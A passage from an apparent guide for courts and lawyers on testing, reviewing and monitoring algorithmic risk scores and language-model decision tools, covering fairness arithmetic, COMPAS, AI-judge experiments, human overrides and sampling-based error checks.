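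A short derivation shows why. Let *p* be the share of a group with the outcome, *R* the share of those people whom the score finds (its recall), and *V* the share of flags that are right (its positive predictive value). In a group of *N* people, the score correctly flags *R* × *p* × *N*. For each correct flag there are (1 − *V*)/*V* wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is *R* × *p* × *N* × (1 − *V*)/*V*. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who do not have the outcome gives:

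False positive rate = *R* × (1 − *V*)/*V* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

In the example, *R* and *V* are the same for both groups, so only the last fraction differs. It is 1 for group A, where the outcome rate is 50 percent, and 0.25 for group B, where the outcome rate is 20 percent. The false positive rate in group B must therefore be a quarter of the rate in group A. The false positive rates would be equal only if the groups had the same outcome rate or the score never flagged anyone wrongly.

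The court could instead try to equalise the error rates. If the score identified 70 percent of cases in both groups and had a false positive rate of 30 percent in both, it would correctly flag 140 people in group B and wrongly flag 240. Only 37 percent of the flags in group B would then be right, compared with 70 percent in group A. Alternatively, the court could keep flags equally reliable in both groups and lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5 percent, but the score would then identify only 17.5 percent of the cases in group A, compared with 70 percent in group B.

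Choosing between these options is again a legal decision. A judge wants a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would have attended every hearing cares more about how often the score flags people like him by mistake. Before choosing, the committee should also ask why the outcome rates differ, since policing may account for part of a difference in rearrests.

### The COMPAS dispute

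The best-known dispute about a risk score concerned how to test it for racial bias. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use, including in the Wisconsin sentencing case *State v. Loomis*. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that people with the same label reoffended at similar rates regardless of race.

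ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right, because ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared positive predictive values. The recorded reoffending rate in the data was higher for black defendants, and a score like COMPAS can't equalise both measures when outcome rates differ. Northpointe therefore could not have answered ProPublica's objection without making flags less reliable for one group or missing more cases in the other, although this doesn't show that COMPAS was fair.

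The choice of measure also affects how reassuring the wider research is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies of pretrial scores. It found that the scores were generally about as accurate for different racial and ethnic groups, although three studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. The review used the kind of measure Northpointe preferred, and comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

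People also dispute whether COMPAS predicts well. In a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, people recruited online who had no legal training predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Unlike judges, the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. In experiments without this feedback, people did considerably worse.

Leaving a characteristic out of a score does not guarantee fairness. Scores that ignore sex can overstate women's risk, because women reoffend less often than men with the same record. Correcting this might require a different cut-off for women, and a lawyer has to advise whether discrimination law allows that. The committee should publish how many people in each group were rightly and wrongly flagged, and how many were rightly and wrongly not flagged. Anyone can then calculate whichever measure they think matters.

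### Having outsiders repeat the test

Outside reviewers should receive the data, the score's formula or a working copy, and the dated pass marks, and try to reproduce the results. Lawyers arrange access and confidentiality and check for conflicts of interest, while the reviewers decide how to rerun the analysis. The test is easy to repeat for a score whose points are published, but harder for COMPAS, because the company publishes little about how the score works and researchers have had to reconstruct it from its results.

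The Canadian research after *Ewert* shows why it matters who tests a tool. Hanson, one of the researchers who tested the two Static tools, had helped develop them, and the prison service tested its own custody scale. The results could still be right, and the study of the Static tools was unfavourable to one of them. But a defence lawyer would reasonably want to see the same results from somebody with no stake in them.

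### Testing a language model

The same six steps apply to a language model, but the model may answer the same question differently each time. A court testing a tool that drafts orders on applications for more time could run each of 60 old files through it ten times. If the tool drafts an order granting an application in six runs and refusing it in four, the outcome depends on chance, which a single run would not have shown. Technical staff choose the number of runs and keep the settings fixed. Judges decide how much variation they can accept, and they should accept much less in the outcome than in the wording.

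Next, the court changes facts that should make no difference, such as the applicant's name or the order in which the parties' documents appear. It should also change facts that ought to make a difference. Only a lawyer can say which facts belong in which test. A tool that refuses every application passes the first test, but it fails the second because it refuses even when the file shows that the applicant was in hospital.

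In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, in both ways. They repeated an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The four versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in the same way, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o act more like the judges, but none worked.

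The experiment covers one imaginary case, with about eight judges for each version, so it can't show how a model would handle a court's ordinary work. Whether GPT-4o passed also depends on what the court wants. If the task is to apply precedent, GPT-4o did better than the judges. But Posner pointed out that law students are also rigid and asked a lecture audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) argue that AI should support human judges, not try to replicate them.

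### Later experiments and newer models

Posner also described a follow-up on choice of law, the rules that determine which state's or country's law governs a dispute. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. The study counted departures from the law as errors, which is fair when the law is a firm rule, but some of those departures may be legitimate decisions when the law gives judges discretion. The law school's report also doesn't name the model versions, which a court would need to know before relying on the result.

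In a larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. Unlike Posner and Saran, Katz and Zamir made the models somewhat less rigid through prompting, for example by asking them to predict what a judge would decide, but the models remained far more rigid than people.

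Results with newer models suggest that "AI" is too broad a category to test. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment with 99 real customer disputes from a cryptocurrency exchange. Volunteer jurors recruited online had already decided them through Kleros, a dispute resolution platform. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were given the same instructions as the jurors. ChatGPT decided 3 of the 99 cases for the customer and Claude decided 14, which was closer to the jurors' results.

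The researchers then replaced Opus 4.7 with its successor, Opus 4.8. The decision changed in 11 cases, and 10 of those changes turned a win for the consumer into a loss. The company's share of wins rose from 86 to 95 percent. If each change had been equally likely to favour either side, ten or more would have favoured the company only about 6 times in 1,000, so the shift was probably not due to chance.

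The researchers concluded from the models' written reasoning that the newer version applied the burden of proof more strictly. That is plausible, but Posner warns that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. The researchers also work for or help govern Kleros, which has a commercial interest in how people resolve disputes. They suggest using a panel of several models, but this would not help if all the models had the same bias.

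A court can rely on a test result only for the model version and instructions that were tested. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner recommends that practitioners test high-stakes advice on several systems, and that parties who expect AI to help decide a dispute consider naming a "model of record" in advance. Naming a version works only while the supplier still offers it.

### When judges disagree about the right answer

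Some questions about a draft have a right answer, such as whether a cited case exists or a deadline has passed, and one careful checker can mark these. For other questions, such as whether the reasoning is sound, the court needs several judges to mark the drafts separately, without knowing whether a clerk or the tool wrote each one. Staff can hide this by mixing the two kinds of draft, removing names and putting everything in the same format. If judges can tell which drafts are the tool's, one who dislikes AI may mark them down, and one who wants to buy the tool may overlook mistakes.

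Judges will often disagree about similar cases. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76 percent of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

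The cases were similar only in their recorded facts, so some of the magistrates' disagreement may come from what they heard in court. When the researchers read a sample of the decisions their models could not explain, they found data errors, charges in other counties and personal details missing from the database. Even so, a tool trained to imitate one of these magistrates would often look wrong to another.

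A court should therefore measure how often its judges agree with each other before measuring how often the tool agrees with them. If two judges reach the same result on 75 percent of the test files, they would fail a requirement that the tool match a judge on 90 percent. A tool that matches a judge on 75 percent of the files agrees with that judge about as often as another judge does. The committee still has to look at the files where the tool and the judges differ, because the tool's mistakes may be worse. For example, a judge might differ from a colleague because they weighed the evidence differently, while the tool might differ because it relied on a document that isn't in the file.

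Averaging the judges' answers can hide their disagreement. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, using the judges' average as the benchmark. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. If, for example, half the judges would impose two years and half six, the average is four. A model that always gave four years would be perfectly consistent and would score as perfectly accurate, even though none of the judges chose that sentence.

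When judges review a system's drafts, asking whether a reasonable judge could have signed each draft is often better than asking whether they would have reached the same result. They should record their answers before discussing them. If they still disagree about whether a draft is acceptable, the court should report the disagreement rather than settle it by majority vote, because a litigant could appear before any of those judges.

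### What the AI arbitrator's developer has published

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a large private arbitration body, launched a system that raises most of these problems. Its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes a tool for two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses. Both parties must agree to use it, and they then submit their documents and check the tool's summaries of their arguments. The tool drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues.

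The association trained the tool on its own construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), and refined it with examples labelled by experts. Mayer Brown (2025) quotes an association representative as saying the system "is designed to replicate a human judgment". Past awards are therefore the reference standard, and they reflect disagreement between arbitrators. Courts rarely review whether an award was right, so a mistaken award can easily remain in the training data as a correct answer.

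The American Arbitration Association says that starting with a narrow type of case allowed it to test its AI arbitrator's accuracy, but its launch announcement gives no accuracy figures. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* reports early test results only for speed and cost, with cases 20 to 25 percent faster and at least 35 percent cheaper. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the association says a case can take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That is a reduction of 40 to 50 percent, about twice the time saving reported from the early tests.

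These savings could not have been calculated from completed cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued its first award by March 2026. The American Arbitration Association's June 2026 statement, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, explains the safeguards at length but contains no test results.

The safeguards are useful, but they don't replace a test. The parties can correct a summary that misses an argument, but they don't see the draft award before the arbitrator signs it, so they can't point out faulty reasoning in time. The arbitrator has to find those errors, and the association has not published how often arbitrators catch them. It could measure this by planting errors in draft awards and counting how many the arbitrators correct.

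A fuller test would use old disputes that were not in the training data. Several arbitrators would decide each dispute without seeing the tool's draft, and the association would run each file through the tool repeatedly. It would then publish how often the arbitrators agreed with each other and with the tool. Using the AI arbitrator is voluntary, so a lawyer can ask for these figures, and for the version of the model that was tested, before her client consents.

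## Reviewing the system's output in an individual case

A system that has passed its tests will still be wrong about some people. In the hypothetical court described earlier, the bail score flagged 30 defendants, and 16 of them attended every hearing. All 30 flags look the same, so the judge has to use the case file and the bail hearing to tell those 16 from the rest. An official deciding whether to stop someone's benefit because of a fraud flag has the same problem.

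### Five checks before relying on an output

If she can, a judge should read the file and write down a provisional view, such as "release, lives with his parents, one missed hearing three years ago", before she looks at the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which judges were prone to anchoring, meaning that their estimates moved towards a figure they had already seen. A fraud investigator usually can't work in this order, because the system's flag is the reason she was given the file.

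People who commit to a view before seeing the score may be reluctant to change it. In a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which the review also covers, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases when they saw algorithmic advice. This reluctance protects a judge from being misled by a bad score, but it can also lead her to disregard a good one. When the score and her note disagree, she should therefore look for the fact that explains the difference before she dismisses either.

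Next, defence counsel checks the inputs. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the American bail score, uses nine factors covering a defendant's age and criminal history, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). She can compare them with the court record in a couple of minutes if someone gives her the list. Wrong inputs are also the easiest errors to prove.

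She then asks whether the case resembles the cases the court tested the system on. Suppose a defendant moved to the country last year. His score counts no earlier convictions or missed hearings, but only because nobody has his foreign records. All the inputs match the available records, but the score is still close to meaningless for him.

Fourth, the judge can check her reasons by crossing out every reference to the score and seeing whether the remaining text still supports the order. Finally, both sides need to know the score and the facts behind it in time to respond, which the rules on private communications generally already require.

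The times in this table are rough estimates for a short bail score, not measurements.

| Check | Minutes if the court has prepared | Minutes if it has not | Preparation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note a provisional view | 1 | 1 | None |
| Check the inputs | 2 | 10 or more | A list of the facts used, sent to both sides |
| Compare with the tested cases | 1 | Not possible in a hearing | A one-page summary of who was in the test |
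| Write reasons that stand alone | 2 | 2 | None |
| Tell the parties | 0 | 5 | Disclosure before the hearing |

A six-minute review barely fits in a ten-minute bail hearing. For the benefits official with 200 cases to clear, six minutes each adds up to 20 hours. An agency that gives her one day has chosen to leave most of the cases unchecked, whatever its policy requires. It would do better to select fewer cases for full review, including some that the system did not flag.

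### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known judgment on how judges may use risk scores comes from Wisconsin. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

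In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that he could not challenge a score used at his sentencing because the company that produced it kept the formula secret. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and he objected to the score's use of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the decision.

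The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk people from prison, when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and when setting the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score may not be the determining factor in the decision about supervision, and the judge must explain which other factors support the sentence. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate in practice, because a judge who concludes, partly from a score, that supervision would be unsafe has usually also concluded that the defendant will go to prison.

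The court also required any sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores to include written warnings for the judge that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk person, and that nobody has completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population. The report must also include warnings that some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders' risk too high, and that the developer designed COMPAS for decisions by the prison service after sentencing.

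None of the field studies described below compared judges who received such warnings with judges who did not, so whether the warnings change decisions is an open question. There is reason to doubt that they do. A judge who reads that a score may rate minority offenders too high does not learn by how much, so she can't adjust for it. She will also see the same paragraph in every file and may soon stop reading it. A figure would be more useful, such as "of every 30 people flagged in this court, 16 attended all their hearings". A court could put the standard warning in half its reports and local figures in the other half, then compare how closely sentences follow the scores.

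The requirement to give independent reasons is also hard to enforce. Loomis's sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but nobody could test his claim. A dated note of his provisional view, written before he saw the COMPAS score, would have been better evidence than his recollection.

### When judges ignore the output

Human review can fail when people disregard an output that would have helped, follow one that is wrong, or replace a good recommendation with a worse decision of their own. These failures need different remedies, and a single figure such as an override rate can't distinguish them.

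The clearest evidence of judges disregarding a score comes from Virginia. In July 2002 the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences, to keep the least risky quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up the points. If the total fell below the cut-off, a ticked box on the front of the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment.

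Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the risk-score cut-off, who were recommended for diversion, with almost identical people just above it, who were not. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter, so the recommendation had an effect. But fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

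Stevenson and Doleac then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after courts began using the score. Overall imprisonment of the eligible group did not change, because shorter terms for low scorers balanced longer ones for high scorers. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason is that being young raises the score substantially, while judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Use of the score raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In a simulation in which judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points.

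Many of Virginia's overrides therefore reflected disagreement about the purpose of sentencing rather than mistakes about risk. In the version published in the *American Economic Journal*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have meant less imprisonment overall but longer sentences for young people. Judges could also easily disregard the box, because it widened the range of sentences that complied with the state's guidelines. A judge who sent a low-risk offender to jail within the ordinary range did not have to give a written explanation.

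The first randomised field trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing chooses between release on a signed promise and cash bail. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the PSA. Prosecutors could not see or manipulate the numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, across 1,891 cases, the judge followed the PSA 70 percent of the time when it was available, but false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly between cases with and without it.

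Much of the seventy percent agreement between the judge and the tool would have occurred even if the judge had not seen its recommendations. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis of the trial, also compares the tool's recommendations with decisions the judge made without seeing them. In 54.1 percent of those cases, the tool recommended release on a signature and the judge ordered it. In another 20.7 percent, the judge released someone on a signature although the tool recommended cash bail.

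*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the analysis of the trial covers only one judge, and argues that the design of such a trial can change how a judge responds. A judge who gets a score in only some of her cases may treat it differently from one who gets a score in every case. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, to estimate how well judges would decide with and without the score, and how well the score would do alone. The comparison is more credible because the researchers had all the information the judges had at the time of decision.

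Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the field studies that risk scores have had at most modest effects and that judges show no sign of relying on them too much. The first conclusion is well supported. A review of 22 observational studies found somewhat less imprisonment where courts used scores, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The second conclusion goes further than the evidence, partly because the review does not discuss what happened in Kentucky.

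### When judges follow the output

Kentucky has used pretrial risk scores since 1976. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* reproduces the version in force from March 2011, which gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a change in June 2011 gave judges a recommendation as well as the score if the score fell below a cut-off. Above the cut-off, judges continued to see only the score.

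*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction. It found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the margin, even though the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants' risk. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made the consequences of a mistake less serious for the judge. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, she can say she followed the official advice.

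Evidence from judicial elections fits this explanation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. In Virginia, judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have.

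Judges may also follow recommendations for some defendants more than for others. In the Virginia courts where the score had the most influence, racial disparities in sentencing grew, partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants with high scores than with black defendants with the same scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. A court that checks only the score for bias will miss differences in how judges apply it, so it also has to compare override rates between groups.

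Albright's result shows that advice changes decisions, and some of those changes were probably improvements. None of this proves that judges followed wrong recommendations. To count the wrong recommendations that people accept, researchers need cases where they know the right answer.

### A language-model experiment with known answers

When a company buys an unpaid debt and sues in the Superior Court of Los Angeles, the defendant usually doesn't respond, so court staff have to check whether the claim meets the legal requirements before a judge grants it. Staff attorneys have about four minutes for each file, and files average about 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, trained law students checked 188 granted cases against a detailed guide, with three students reviewing each case. Four percent of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment, and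 another 10 percent should have led to a smaller award.

The researchers built a language-model assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and cites the passage it relies on. They gave 66 other law students 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with at most ten minutes per case. Students used the assistant in half the reviews. With it, average accuracy rose from about 88 to 94 percent, and students saved 12.8 seconds per requirement, or about a minute and a half over the seven requirements in a case.

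The difference between the groups varied by type of defect. In each group, 11 reviews involved a defect that should have barred judgment. Students rejected the claim in eight of these without the assistant and in nine with it. Where the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed, detection rose from 11 of 18 without the assistant to 17 of 18 with it. Where the documents did not prove who owned the debt, each group caught the problem only three times out of six. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions about any one requirement.

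On most requirements, some assisted students over-relied on the assistant, accepting a wrong recommendation in a case that an unassisted student had judged correctly. Assisted students still caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by over-relying on it. The design probably helped, since earlier research cited in the paper found that people rely more on wrong advice when it comes with a fluent explanation, and less when they receive evidence they can check.

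The participants were students, who had more time than the court's attorneys and used an explicit checklist, which the court doesn't normally do. The trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan, described earlier, involved sitting judges, but its published results do not show how many errors they caught. A court that wants to know how its own judges review a language model's work will have to run a test like the Los Angeles one with those judges.

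### When overrides lower accuracy

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used a large data set of bail decisions to test whether overrides show that human review is working. The decisions come from a single US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The court assigned cases to judges at random, which let the researchers build on the method of Kleinberg and colleagues described earlier.

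They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges predicted misconduct no better than if they had chosen at random which cases to override. The remaining 10 percent were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to predict whether a person would miss a hearing or commit a crime. This explanation is tentative because the study covered 62 judges, and only about six were in the better group.

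These results do not conflict with the finding from Dane County that the PSA made more errors than the judge. The places and tools were different, and overrides can improve on a recommendation only to the extent that it is wrong. Whether predictive accuracy is a fair test of overrides also depends on the law. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to assess their overrides by that outcome. In Virginia, a judge who overrode a high score because the defendant was 19 was pursuing a lawful aim, but the override would have counted against her in a test of predictive accuracy.

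A ban on overrides would also stop the judges who use them well. A better rule would require a judge to name the fact that justifies an override and say whether the score already includes it. If she writes "two earlier convictions" and the score counts convictions, she is counting them twice. The court can also tell each judge whether the people she released against the system's recommendation returned to court, but it can't tell her whether those she detained would have returned.

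### Green's and Elish's objections

Many laws and policies treat human review as the main protection against a faulty system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that most people cannot do what they ask. Green thinks the policies are also harmful, because an agency can adopt a flawed tool and answer critics by pointing to the official who has the final say. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works, with a democratic body reviewing both before the agency goes ahead.

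The finding that judges often ignore scores only partly answers Green's argument. It shows that judges don't automatically follow the tool, but the argument also covers people who override it badly, and Angelova and colleagues found many who do. A stronger reply is that review without a tool can be poor too. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment in Los Angeles, the court rejected none, although six had defects that should have barred judgment. An imperfect reviewer with an imperfect tool may still do better than a reviewer without one, and the Los Angeles experiment suggests that good design can bring about that improvement.

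A person who loses her liberty or income can also demand reasons from a judge and challenge them on appeal. This justifies requiring a judge to decide, even if it doesn't improve accuracy, but it doesn't entitle an agency to claim that the judge will catch the system's errors. The main strength of Green's proposal is that it separates these two claims. Its weakness is that there is almost no evidence about oversight of most tools, so if agencies applied his test strictly, they would block useful systems along with bad ones.

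Some courts and lawyers hope to fill the gap by recording that someone has checked the output. Williams largely disagrees with this approach, although he is sometimes read as supporting it. He thinks checklists, training and certified review have become substitutes for measured error rates. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), for example, a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. Williams wants researchers to measure how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, for each tool and task.

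He does mention a New York judge who concluded that process records, such as draft histories and prompt logs, are the only evidence courts have for now. New York's courts already keep the prompts of judges and staff as records open to audit and disclosure. The two positions are compatible if the records contain the right information. A signed form shows only that a review took place. If each file contains the judge's provisional view, the output and the final decision, the court can work out how often the output changed the judge's mind, and whether the change was for the better in cases where the outcome later becomes known.

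Courts can measure more directly how often reviewers catch errors by planting some, as suggested earlier for the AI arbitrator. Suppose a supervisor inserts 20 wrong summaries among 200, and reviewers catch 14. The court then knows that its reviewers miss roughly three in ten errors. The signed forms would show only that all 200 reviews were completed. The supervisor has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them, and reviewers should be told in general terms that such tests happen.

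Elish (2019) raises a different objection in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator of a highly automated system absorbs the blame for a failure, even if they had little control, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. A judge who spends eight minutes with the file and signs an order based on a faulty summary is in a similar position.

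Albright's evidence from Kentucky seems to conflict with this, since judges there apparently used the recommendation to protect themselves, but both findings can be true. A judge who follows the recommendation can put some of the blame for a mistake on the system, while one who overrides it and turns out to be wrong takes all the blame herself. That gives her a reason to defer even when her own view is better, and telling her to exercise independent judgment does not remove that reason.

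A court can reduce this pressure by treating a reasoned override as proper work even if the defendant later misses a hearing. It can also record, along with the reviewer's name, how long she had, what error figures she received and whether she could see the source documents. If the order later proves wrong, an appeal court or complaints body can then see whether she was careless or the procedure's designers had left her no way to find the mistake.

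## Monitoring a system in use and stopping it

A judge who finds an invented witness in a machine-written summary can correct her own order, but she can't tell whether the same tool has misled her colleagues, because each judge sees only their own cases. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab therefore want courts to look for patterns of error and bias across all cases, as well as have people check each output. The EU AI Act requires deploying bodies to suspend a risky system but doesn't set the error rate at which to stop, so each body has to choose one, preferably before launch, when nobody depends on the system yet.

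### A monitoring plan

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to make 2,000 decisions a month about whether it has overpaid people. The limits in this plan are invented. A real agency would set them according to the harm caused by wrongly claiming a debt.

| What to measure | Who measures it | How often | What the result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in a random sample of 400 decisions | Reviewers outside the team that runs the system | Quarterly | Suspend if the true error rate could plausibly be above 4 percent |
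| Errors in each group | The same reviewers, with a statistician | Quarterly | Suspend for that group if its rate is clearly above 4 percent; check more cases if the result is uncertain |
| Overrides and the reasons for them | An analyst | Monthly | Read the files if the rate rises or falls by half |
| Successful appeals | The agency's lawyer | Monthly | Search all decisions for any fault that an appeal reveals |
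| Complaints | The complaints office, with local legal aid groups | Monthly | Investigate if several people describe the same problem |
| Version changes | Technical staff | At every change | Block the new version until it passes the original test |

For some faults, the agency should stop the system whatever the error rate. For example, if the programmers left out a hardship exception, the agency should stop making the affected decisions as soon as someone confirms the fault, even if it affects only one claimant in a thousand.

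The plan should name the official who can suspend the system, and this shouldn't be the programme director, whose budget may depend on the debts the system finds. The official also needs a practical way to stop it, and DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab consider an emergency switch essential. The agency should test the switch before launch and decide what staff will do once the system is off. Stopping a debt calculation usually harms nobody, but stopping a system that calculates benefits could leave people without rent money. The agency might therefore keep paying last month's amount until staff can work out the new one.

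### Why appeals alone mislead

An agency cannot work out its error rate from appeals, and it may make many mistakes even if few appeals succeed. Suppose 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a rate of 5 percent, and 100 people appeal, 40 of them successfully. The agency could divide 40 by 10,000 and report an error rate of 0.4 percent, while a critic could divide 40 by 100 and report 40 percent.

Most people never appeal, and those who do are not a random sample. Some don't understand the letter or don't have the time, and others never see it. Teddy Broe, a benefit recipient in Michigan, did not at first protest when the state decided in July 2014 that he had been ineligible. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he wrote to the agency nine months later to explain that he had not received its earlier messages. By then it was claiming more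 than $8,000. Anyone judging the system by its appeals during those nine months would have assumed he accepted the decision.

Appeals are better at revealing what kind of mistake a system makes. If one claimant shows that the software counted her rent deposit as income, the agency has reason to look for every other case in which the software made the same mistake.

### How many decisions to check

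A random sample avoids the problem because it includes people who didn't appeal. Suppose reviewers check 299 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of all 299 being right would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5 percent. The agency can therefore say, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that the error rate is below about 1 percent. When reviewers find no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives roughly the highest plausible error rate.

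A lawyer should not insist on a sample with no errors. Even if a system is wrong in only one of every 200 decisions, a sample of 299 decisions will contain at least one error more than three-quarters of the time.

Suppose reviewers instead find 12 errors in 400 decisions. The best estimate of the error rate is 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.7 to 5.2 percent (using Wilson's formula, which works well for small percentages). The agency's limit of 4 percent falls inside that interval, so the result doesn't show whether the system is within the limit. Someone has to decide whether the agency or the claimants should bear that uncertainty, much as courts do with rules on the burden of proof.

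Under the plan above, the agency must suspend the system unless the whole interval is below 4 percent, so 9 errors in 400 are enough to stop it. If the agency waited until the whole interval was above 4 percent, it would keep the system running until reviewers found 24 errors. The strict rule is better when the software can take away money or liberty, although it will sometimes stop a system whose true error rate is within the limit. Checking more cases narrows the interval and makes such unnecessary suspensions rarer. For software that sorts incoming mail, an agency could reasonably choose the looser rule.

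The arithmetic assumes that reviewers recognise every error. As in the review of individual cases, they should note their own answer before they see the system's. If they still miss three errors in ten, the sample probably contains about 17 errors rather than the 12 they found, an error rate of 4.3 percent.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5 percent chance of raising one, a sound system has about a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sensible response to a borderline result is to draw a second, larger sample at once and set a deadline, so that the agency can't keep sampling until it gets the answer it wants.

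These methods suit decisions that a reviewer can mark right or wrong. A reviewer cannot do this for a bail score on the day of the hearing, because the court has to wait to see which released defendants return for their court dates. It then has to compare the results with those from the original validation.

### Small groups need their own samples

Suppose 20 of the 400 sampled decisions concern people who speak a minority language, and 4 of the 12 errors are in those decisions. The error rate for this group is 20 percent, against about 2 percent for everyone else. The interval for the group is wide, from about 8 to 42 percent, but all of it is above the agency's limit, so the agency has enough evidence to suspend the system for that group.

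A small sample with no errors does not rule out a substantial error rate. If reviewers check 40 cases from a group and find nothing wrong, they have ruled out only error rates above about 7 percent. An agency could truthfully report "no errors found in this group" even if its system wrongly demands money from one in twenty of the group's members.
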